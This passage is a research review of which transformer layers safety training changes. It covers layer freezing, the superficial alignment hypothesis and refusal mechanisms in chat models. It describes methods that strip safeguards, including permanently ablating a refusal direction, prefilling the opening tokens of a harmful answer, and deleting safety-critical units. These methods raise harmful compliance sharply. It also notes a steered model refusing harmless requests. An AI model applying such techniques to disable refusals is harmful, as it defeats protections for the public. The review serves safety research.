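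A positive slope doesn't guarantee that change rises steadily with depth, either. The SimCSE objective trains a model to give matching vectors to two passes over the same sentence. When the small language model Pythia-160m was trained on it, change peaked at 1.18 at 40% depth and fell to 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still 0.42 because the layers nearest the input changed so little.

The runs with the bottom half frozen show how much of the change the upper layers can supply. For BERT-base on missing words, the final hidden states moved by 0.323 with the freeze and 0.330 without it. For GPT-2 on next-token prediction, the figures were 0.756 and 0.795. RWKV was different on SimCSE, where freezing cut the change from 0.940 to 0.635. An equal amount of change isn't necessarily the same change, and the distances can't show whether the frozen models learned as well. (These runs also had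 no true frozen prefix. Hidden states in the frozen half of BERT still moved slightly, presumably because the token embeddings below them kept training.)

### Giving every layer the same relative update

Upper layers might change most only because the error signal reaches them first and is strongest there, as Merchant and colleagues had warned. Billa tested this with an equal-step control. After every optimiser step, the control rescaled each layer's update to one-thousandth the size of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the slope should have vanished.

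Whether it survived seemed to depend on the layout of the model's layers. In a sequential layer, attention adds its output to the hidden state before the feed-forward network reads it. In a parallel layer, both read the same hidden state and add their outputs together. The table gives slopes for models that continued training on their original pretraining objective.

| Model | Layout | Standard training | Equal steps |
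|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In the five small models, across four objectives each, sequential layouts kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, while parallel layouts clearly kept one in only two of eight, both in CodeGen. This contrast did not hold above a billion parameters, where the slope rose from zero to 0.265 in Pythia, which has a parallel layout, and fell to 0.099 in OPT, which has a sequential one. This shows that the small-model rule doesn't generalise, but one model of each kind and a single objective are too little evidence to establish a new rule.

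The training objective mattered as well. When all layers took steps of equal size, SimCSE lost its positive slope in all four next-token models, but not in BERT. Billa attributes this to the control itself, which mostly amplified noise in the lower layers because they received almost no gradient from SimCSE.

A slope that survives equal steps doesn't prove that the upper layers have more to learn, because hidden states are running sums and small changes in many layers can add up on the way to the top. Billa's models also trained only on Wikipedia text, with objectives such as predicting words or matching sentences. None of them learned to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences, which safety fine-tuning usually involves.

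### Changed layers and needed layers

A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning even though other layers might have done the same job if it had been frozen. A lower layer may need only a small change, yet every layer above it may depend on that change. Only an experiment that restricts which layers can train, like Merchant and colleagues' freezing test, can show which changes were necessary.

Billa ran two small experiments of this kind. The first compared adding LoRA matrices to the layers that had changed most with adding them to randomly chosen layers, using the same number of trainable parameters. When BERT predicted missing words, training the most-changed layers did worse than training random ones, with a loss of 2.440 against 2.305. For Mamba, where change is much more concentrated in the top layers, training the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons, mostly by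 small margins. Spreading the same number of parameters over every layer did better than both in most cases.

The second experiment unfroze layers from the top down until the loss came within 5% of the loss from full training. Mamba needed the top two of its 24 layers for next-token prediction, and BERT needed the top six of its 12 for predicting missing words. Both needed every layer for SimCSE, even though BERT's changes had leaned more towards the top with SimCSE, where the slope was 0.546, about twice the slope for missing words. The experiment may overstate how many layers BERT needs for SimCSE, because its loss there was only about 0.001, and 5% of that is a very small margin.

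Another way to identify the important layers is to undo their training. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five chat models on five datasets each. They restored a few neighbouring layers to their earlier weights and measured how much the loss rose. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model.

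This is evidence against a strong form of the task-dependence view, since it suggests that which layers are important depends mostly on the model. However, the five datasets all consisted of instructions or questions in text, and they differed from one another less than a task with blurred photographs differs from one with reversed labels.

The layers that did the most harm when undone were below the top, and tended to be those where hidden states already changed most from one layer to the next before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, these were roughly layers 8 to 14. The link was weak in the base version of Llama-2-7B, so it may not help a developer who is about to give a model its first safety training. Undoing a layer is also not a direct test of freezing it from the start, because undoing can break the co-adaptation between layers that trained together.

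In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared which layers change most during fine-tuning with which layers most need training, using OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The weights changed most near the output. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change in the attention matrices grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. They then divided each model into fifths by depth, applied LoRA to different combinations of fifths, and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For every model, the best combination left out the first and last fifths.

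| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best arrangement | Depth of the layers it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | 20–40% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 20–80% |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 20–60% |

Training only the bottom fifth gave 0.22 on the 13B model and 0.25 on the 32B model. Training only the top fifth of the 1B model gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for training all its layers. So the layers that changed most were among the worst to train alone.

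Zhao and colleagues recommend the band from 20% to 80% of the model's depth, but the whole band was best only for the 13B model. The gains on the two larger models are also uncertain, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems and a gap of three points is less than two standard errors. The gap of nearly ten points on the 7B model is too large to be sampling error, but it comes from the best of several arrangements, and picking the best result tends to overstate the gap.

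They ran a similar comparison on ToxiGen, a task closer to safety in which a model must tell hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. With the 13B model divided into tenths, accuracy was 0.450 for the tenth nearest the input, 0.477 in the middle and 0.382 for the tenth nearest the output. The curve has the same shape as before, but random guessing would score about 0.5, so none of these arrangements produced a useful detector of hateful text.

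### Freezing the top or the bottom

Two other studies from 2026 froze opposite ends of a model and made opposite recommendations. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for freezing the upper half. Their diagnostic, LayerTracer, tracks the probability of the model's final answer from layer to layer and measures how the output changes when the context is blanked out at each depth. In the Qwen3 models, the answer formed mainly in the upper layers, while the lower layers were more sensitive to the blanking. They concluded that engineers should freeze the upper layers and train the lower ones.

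They tested the rule by training Qwen3-0.6B further on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. The scores are percentages correct on two Chinese exams.

| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.62 | 25.11 |
| Upper half (lower half frozen) | 25.39 | 25.17 |
| Lower half (upper half frozen) | 29.40 | 28.25 |

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Two of the three models barely beat that, and the best was only a few points above it. Wu and colleagues report no variation over five repeats, but they repeated only the evaluation, which always gives the same answers, and not the training. The models' sample outputs are also poor. When asked to complete a sentence contrasting Beijing, the capital of China, with Shanghai, the better half-frozen model wrote that Shanghai became the capital after 1949.

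There is no score from before the extra training, so it isn't clear that any of the three models learned anything useful for the exams. Qwen3's original training used about 36 trillion tokens, and the new text was a much smaller public collection. Freezing the upper half may have done the least damage to what the model already knew. The result would then be about preserving abilities, and would be weak evidence about which layers can acquire new ones.

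In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They trained it with reinforcement learning while freezing the lower, middle or upper third of its layers.

Three of their scores separate seeing from reasoning. "Vision" counts questions that the model gets right with the image but wrong when a black square replaces the image. "Alignment" counts mathematics problems that it gets right both from the image and from a written description. "Reasoning" measures performance on mathematics problems in text alone. The last two columns of the table show results on standard tests of mathematics with pictures.

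| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| All layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Lower third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Upper third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

With the upper third of the layers frozen, reinforcement learning still raised the reasoning score from 26 to 34, the same as with every layer training, and raised alignment to 27 instead of 29. Li and colleagues' conclusion that freezing those layers eliminates the gains is therefore too strong. The evidence that the lower third can stay frozen is better, since the model trained that way equalled or beat full training on everything except MathVerse. The first three scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that each test had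 about 100 questions, so differences of two to four points could easily be chance.

The weights had changed most in the middle third of the layers. Freezing that third produced the highest reasoning score in the table and the lowest vision score, so whether those layers needed training depends on the ability being measured.

A second experiment also complicates the case for the upper layers. Li and colleagues took models trained with three published recipes and copied thirds of each model's layers from the version after reinforcement learning into the version before it. Copying the middle and upper thirds improved reasoning by 1 to 4 points in all three recipes, but in one recipe, copying only the lower third improved it by 19 points.

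### Why the recommendations differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models were learning and how the researchers judged success. Zhao and colleagues trained on supervised examples and tested whether a model could solve mathematics problems, while Wu and colleagues trained on raw text and tested what the model still knew. A developer could reasonably freeze the upper layers to protect knowledge during a long run on lower-quality text, but train the middle layers when teaching a new skill.

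The stage of training matters too. Li and colleagues froze lower layers that supervised fine-tuning had already adjusted to the same kind of problem. In AutoFreeze, the bottom layers likewise changed early in fine-tuning and then settled. Training the lower third may have been necessary in the first stage even if it can stay frozen in the second. The same could be true of safety training, which often begins with supervised examples and continues with preference data or reinforcement learning.

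The design of the comparisons explains some of the rest. Chen and colleagues found in some setups that the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the number of trainable layers. If that also holds here, a fifth of the layers would train best at about five times the rate that suits all of them. When a comparison uses the same rate for both arrangements, either could do better just because the rate happened to suit it.

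| Study | Comparison | Same number of trainable parameters? | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One block against all layers | No | Searched separately for each |
| Zhao and colleagues | Some fifths against all layers | Unclear | Possible confound |
| Wu and colleagues | Lower half against upper half | Yes, about 0.3 billion each | One rate for all runs |
| Wu and colleagues | Lower half against all layers | No, 0.3 billion against 0.6 billion | One rate for all runs |
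| Li and colleagues | One frozen third against another | Roughly | Same settings for all runs |

Zhao and colleagues say in one place that the number of trainable parameters was nearly constant, and in another that it was smaller for the middle layers. This makes their comparison with all-layer LoRA the hardest to interpret, even though it produced the largest gain in a language model. Comparisons between sections of equal size are more reliable. When Zhao and colleagues compared equal tenths on ToxiGen, training the middle worked better than training either end, and Wu and colleagues found that training the lower half worked better than training the upper half. But both sets of scores were close to chance.

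The best evidence for task dependence therefore still comes from image classifiers, where Lee and colleagues knew what had changed in the data and tuned each arrangement separately. The experiments on language models are good reason to distrust any fixed rule, including the rule of training the layers that change most, but they don't show how to predict which layers a particular safety dataset will need. Experiments that train a safety behaviour directly, such as preference training confined to the top or bottom layers, are a better guide to that than measurements of where the model changes.

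## The case that safety training changes very little of the model

The first two views don't give developers a firm rule for choosing which layers to train. On the small-change view, the choice matters less because a pretrained model already has nearly everything that safe behaviour needs. Its pretraining data includes text about phishing, the people phishing harms, and people who refuse to take part in crimes. Safety training then only has to link one kind of request to one kind of reply.

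### A thousand examples

The idea began as a claim about fine-tuning in general. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. On this view, alignment (here, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) mostly teaches the model which style or format to use with people.

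To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the figure was 65%.

Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. That is a large effect for 13 examples, but the model is still far too unsafe for a public product. Zhou and colleagues trained the whole model, so their result is evidence about how much data a behaviour needs, but not about how much of the network has to change.

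*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that tests like these mostly measure chat style. They leave out abilities such as mathematics and tool use, which developers also build after pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to undefined terms in the hypothesis, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It offers a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a task.

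The hypothesis may hold up best for safety. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), researchers isolated the superficial part of what alignment had taught a model and added only that part to the base model (the model before fine-tuning). This reproduced much of alignment's effect, especially on safety and toxicity tests, but not all of it.

### The refusal direction

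The best-known evidence for a small change comes from inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just before the reply began. For each layer, they then calculated

r = (mean hidden state for harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state for harmless instructions).

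This difference-in-means vector points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one. Each layer gives one candidate vector for each token that the chat format places between the request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions without disturbing the model's other answers.

They used the chosen vector in two ways. To remove the direction, they replaced every hidden state x with

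x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along it. If r̂ were (1, 0) and x were (3, 2), the result would be (0, 2). They did this in every layer and at every token. To add the direction, they added r to the hidden states at a single layer, the one it came from.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing a single direction from each model's activations sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

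The direction can also be removed permanently by subtracting r̂r̂ᵀW from each matrix W whose output is added to the hidden states. This has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs, and the computation cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9% before. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

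Explicit instructions could apparently still make Llama-2 refuse after this direction was removed, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on the direction alone. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests. With its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, it did so for only 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The edited Qwen models, however, kept answering even with Llama-2's prompt.

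Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and note that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their work also describes what a finished chat model relies on to refuse, and safety training may not have added all of that. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models refuse some requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). If so, safety training may largely strengthen a response the base model already had.

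### One direction or several

Later work found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) froze the whole model and trained only a vector. They adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing these vectors did less unintended damage than removing the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 61.1% to 56.7% after removing the trained vector, compared with 52.8% after removing the difference-in-means direction.

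They then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors in which every mixture with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. They call the region formed by these mixtures a concept cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They also found directions that work independently, so that intervening on one doesn't change another's role. Five dimensions is still very few for a hidden state with thousands.

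Joad and colleagues studied a wider range of refusals, computing a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests that lack necessary information, and requests for things a model can't do. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding almost any of them strongly enough made the three models they tested refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or its lack of a body as its reason.

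Removing directions gave different results. On a shared set of requests the models had refused, removing the direction for general safety refusals turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories converted 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. (Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma.) Refusal therefore seems to have a large shared component, but finding it may require examples of many kinds of refusal.

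### The first few tokens of a reply

Another version of the view concerns the text that the model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base versions one token at a time. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the same first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, then compared their probabilities for token k using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

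D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

where p and q are the chat and base models' probabilities and the sum covers every possible next token v. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A base model can even look safe if someone else writes the opening words of its answer. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer when Qi and colleagues supplied those words.

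| Base model | No opening supplied | "I cannot" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

This gives training a shortcut. Suppose a harmful answer begins with the token "Sure". If training reduces the probability of "Sure" to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero, even if the model would still continue it perfectly if someone else typed that word. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

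They reduced this weakness by changing the training data. Using 256 harmful requests, they trained the model to break off and refuse, often after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The success rate of the 40-token attack fell to 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older model, a measure of general helpfulness, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In a separate experiment, they changed the loss used in later fine-tuning so that it strongly discouraged changes to the model's probabilities for the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes for later ones. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of test requests, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. Unlike freezing, this method limits changes to the model's outputs and leaves every layer free to change.

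Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They attribute it to early tokens receiving stronger gradients than later ones during training. Qi and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that ordinary safety data almost never shows a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer.

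Both could be true, but the pattern isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared three models trained in stages with models trained by standard DPO. On average, the staged training suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

A small difference in the output can also hide a larger one inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer. Hidden states at that marker separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer went on, while hidden states at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. The model evidently still represents harm well after its word choices stop showing it.

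### Safety-critical units

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Li and Kim apply the idea to individual parts of the network. A model that can fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge to do so. Li and Kim therefore hypothesize that safety training only has to teach the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and give it a few stock ways to refuse.

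If the choice is that simple, a small part of the model should be enough to make it. Li and Kim looked for that part among the model's units, their term for the neurons and channels inside the attention and feed-forward networks. They gave each unit two scores, one from safety prompts and one from general prompts. Each score was the amount the unit's activity varied across the prompts, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They then deleted units in order of these scores to see what the model lost. Using this procedure, they identified four kinds of unit.

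| Kind of unit | What it contributes to | Share of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Safety only | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility-critical | General abilities only | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Complex | Both | 70.6% | 85.2% |
| Redundant | Neither | 14.8% | 6.6% |

Deleting the safety-critical units from Llama-2 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 84% when the model had no system prompt. Its average score on general tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. These units, which matter only for safety, make up 1.3% of the model, but safety also depends on the complex units that make up most of it.

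Li and Kim next tested whether freezing the important units would preserve safety during further training. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. In one setup they froze the safety-critical units and the most safety-relevant complex units, together a little over 7% of the model. In another they froze all the safety-critical and complex units. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that drew answers GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

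| Model and new data | Before fine-tuning | No units frozen | About 7% frozen | All safety-critical and complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

In Llama-2, freezing only about 7% of the units prevented roughly half of the damage without lowering scores on general tests. In Llama-3, freezing units prevented only about a fifth to a quarter of the damage. The Llama-3 runs also kept the first 12 layers frozen to save computation, so they don't isolate the effect of freezing units.

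The last column is evidence against the idea that safety is located in an identifiable set of units. The rate of highly harmful answers still rose at least fifteenfold with about 72% of Llama-2 frozen, including every unit that Li and Kim had linked to safety. The remaining units could evidently learn to override the frozen ones.

Li and Kim also took the original Llama-7B, froze everything except the 20% of units they judged redundant, and trained those on Alpaca. The model scored 3.5 on the first turn of a conversation test, compared with 2.83 when all the units were trained. So training a small set of units was enough to teach the model to follow instructions, at least by the modest standard of this model and dataset. Li and Kim did not repeat the experiment with refusals.

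### Four meanings of "thin"

Researchers call safety training "shallow" or "superficial" on the strength of quite different measurements. It could be thin in at least four ways.

| Thin in terms of | What is small | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | The part of the reply where the model differs most from its base version | Qi and colleagues; Bach and colleagues |
| Directions | The number of dimensions of the hidden state that control refusal | Arditi and colleagues; Wollschläger and colleagues |
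| Parameters | The share of the model that only safety depends on | Li and Kim |
| Layers | The number of layers that must change, or how near the output they are | None of these studies tested this |

Only the last bears directly on freezing lower layers, and it doesn't follow from any of the others.

Knowing which output tokens safety training affects doesn't tell us which layers it changed. Even the first word of a refusal depends on every layer, so training could have raised its probability by changing layer 2, layer 30 or all of them, and the KL divergence at the output would look the same. A change confined to the top layer could also affect every token of a long reply.

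A single direction can also arise at any depth, since if layer 5 adds a multiple of r̂, every later layer can read it. Arditi and colleagues found their most effective directions at very different depths, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. They excluded the last fifth of the layers from the search, so these results don't show how effective directions there might have been. Their permanent edit removes only one direction, but it changes the token embeddings and matrices in every layer.

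Each layer of Llama-2-7B holds about 3% of the model's weights, so 1.3% of its units could fit inside half a layer. They could equally be spread across all 32 layers, in which case freezing the bottom half would fix about half of them in place. Li and Kim mention a 2025 study in which Zhao, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied OLMo2) traced safety to fewer than 1% of neurons, mainly in early attention layers. Safety would then depend on few parameters, most of them near the input.

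### Whether a few upper layers would be enough

Even if refusal is a small addition to the model, training only a few upper layers may not be enough to teach it. Suppose a developer freezes layers 0 to 23 of a 32-layer base model and trains the top eight on refusals. This will work only if the hidden states after layer 23 already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the top eight layers can learn to turn that distinction into a refusal.

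Work on refusal directions makes the first condition plausible for plain requests, because harmful and harmless ones are far apart in the middle layers of many chat models. But those models had already had safety training, which may have helped create the separation. Li and Kim found a hint of this when they compared models with and without safety training. They followed a malicious request with the start of either a refusal or a harmful answer, and measured how far each addition moved the hidden states. The gap between the two distances grew gradually over layers 0 to 7 in the models without safety training, but was large from the first layers onwards in the safety-trained models.

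Ordinary safety training therefore seems to change what the early layers compute, though the model might have learned the same refusals without that change. Swapping weights between a base model and its safety-trained version can help locate the changes that matter.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds, as with parsing in BERT. The first condition could also fail for disguised requests, such as those written in cipher. A model with only its top layers trained could then refuse every plain request in a test set and still answer the disguised ones.

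## How deep in the network the decision to refuse is made

Training only the top few layers to refuse makes most sense if refusal arises in the late layers. Several findings suggest that it might. The last layer produces the words of a refusal, fine-tuning usually changes hidden states most near the output, and a chat model differs from its base version mainly in the first few tokens it writes.

To refuse a request, a model has to represent what the user wants, classify it as harmful, decide to decline, and choose the words. Only the last step has to happen near the output. If the model classifies the request or decides to decline in its lower layers, the frozen layers may include the ones that safety training would otherwise change.

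### Recognising harm

Models separate harmful requests from harmless ones within their first few layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of models from five families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did little better than guessing on the token embeddings, but their accuracy approached 80% after layer 0 and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models gave about the same results as chat models, so this ability seems to come from pretraining.

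The test may have been too easy, though. The malicious questions came from published collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so a classifier could have relied on differences in topic or style. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a related problem with a harm direction read at the last token of each instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the readings depended on which token that was.

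*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) provides broader support by comparing 18 base models with their post-trained versions. Harm was already detectable inside the base models, and post-training did not consistently make it easier to detect. In the base models, the harm signal was stronger in attention than in the feed-forward networks, especially in early layers. After post-training, most of the push towards refusal came from the feed-forward networks. Intervening on attention shifted the refusal signal, but restoring the original feed-forward outputs in later layers removed much of the shift.

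Recognising harm in an agent's behaviour may take more layers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fitted a linear probe to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B to detect harmful conduct over a whole task. The F1 score improved through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer.

### Judging harm and declining

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate inside the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the request. Hidden states at the first token clustered by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests the model went on to answer, while those at the second clustered by whether the model would refuse. Because the two signals differ in token position,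 a search by depth alone can miss the separation.

In a further, causal test, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found, in *LLM-VA*, that the directions for the decision to answer and the judgement of safety were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B, according to *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28.

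The added question has a weakness, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly producing tokens that express refusal, and that it would be worth asking whether models represent the act of declining to answer. The refusal direction may therefore have more to do with the wording of a refusal than with the decision to refuse.

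Activation patching gives a rough idea of where the decision forms. *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat, paired harmful requests such as "Tell me how to make a bomb" with harmless ones such as "Tell me how to make a pie", and copied hidden states from the harmful runs into the harmless runs. At a formatting token just after the request, copying at layers 5 to 15 pushed the model towards refusal. Copying the layer 9 state made the model decline to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply was still about a pie, so the copied state evidently carried the judgement that the request was harmful but not the subject of the request.

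Six attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in layers 5 to 10 were enough to produce a similar effect, although the model refused clearly only when the researchers doubled the heads' outputs. But Arditi reported that the model still refused harmful requests strongly when the researchers switched those heads off, so the heads are one of several routes to refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the layer after which such interventions stop working. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using harmful requests in Indian languages that it had answered. Adding a harm direction at every generated token turned 93% of those answers into refusals at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. On this evidence, the decision to refuse is made around layers 11 and 12, a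 little over 60% of the way up the network. The harm direction at layer 11 was nearly the same in every language they tested, so the model's weaker refusals in Indian languages probably arise after it has recognised the harm.

Adding the direction at layer 10 for a single forward pass made a refusal token more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the decision builds up as the model writes. Each new token goes back in at the bottom of the network, so a conclusion written in the model's reasoning can influence even the lowest layers when the model produces the next token.

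Models also differ in where they commit to refusing and how firmly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that some models commit at the layer where they detect harm, and others at an earlier layer. It also reports that GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering, can detect harm and still be persuaded not to refuse.

### Choosing the words

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-2-7B-Chat forms the wording of its reply by applying the model's final matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which converts them into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. The first layers gave meaningless tokens. Around layers 16 to 24, the tokens became positive in tone for ordinary requests and negative for malicious ones, and gradually turned into the opening words of the reply. The base model showed no such pattern.

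Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removed features linked to harmful content at three depths in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. An AI judge scored how far the model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 5. Removing the features raised the score by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31, it also changed the style from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

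But layer 20 also affects the wording of the refusal. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction at that layer for questions about the model's own instructions, the model still declined, but its use of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, too few to clearly separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal.

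The upper layers can also change whether the model refuses. In the last layer of Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that the feed-forward part pushed towards refusal while attention pushed almost as strongly against it. Halving the attention output turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals, with little loss of fluency. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, found that running or skipping a later layer could reverse a refusal after harmful intent was already readable.

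### Moving weights out of safety-trained models

These experiments examine what a finished model does with a request. Knowing where safety training made the changes that produce refusals is more useful to a developer choosing which layers to train. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* by copying selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training.

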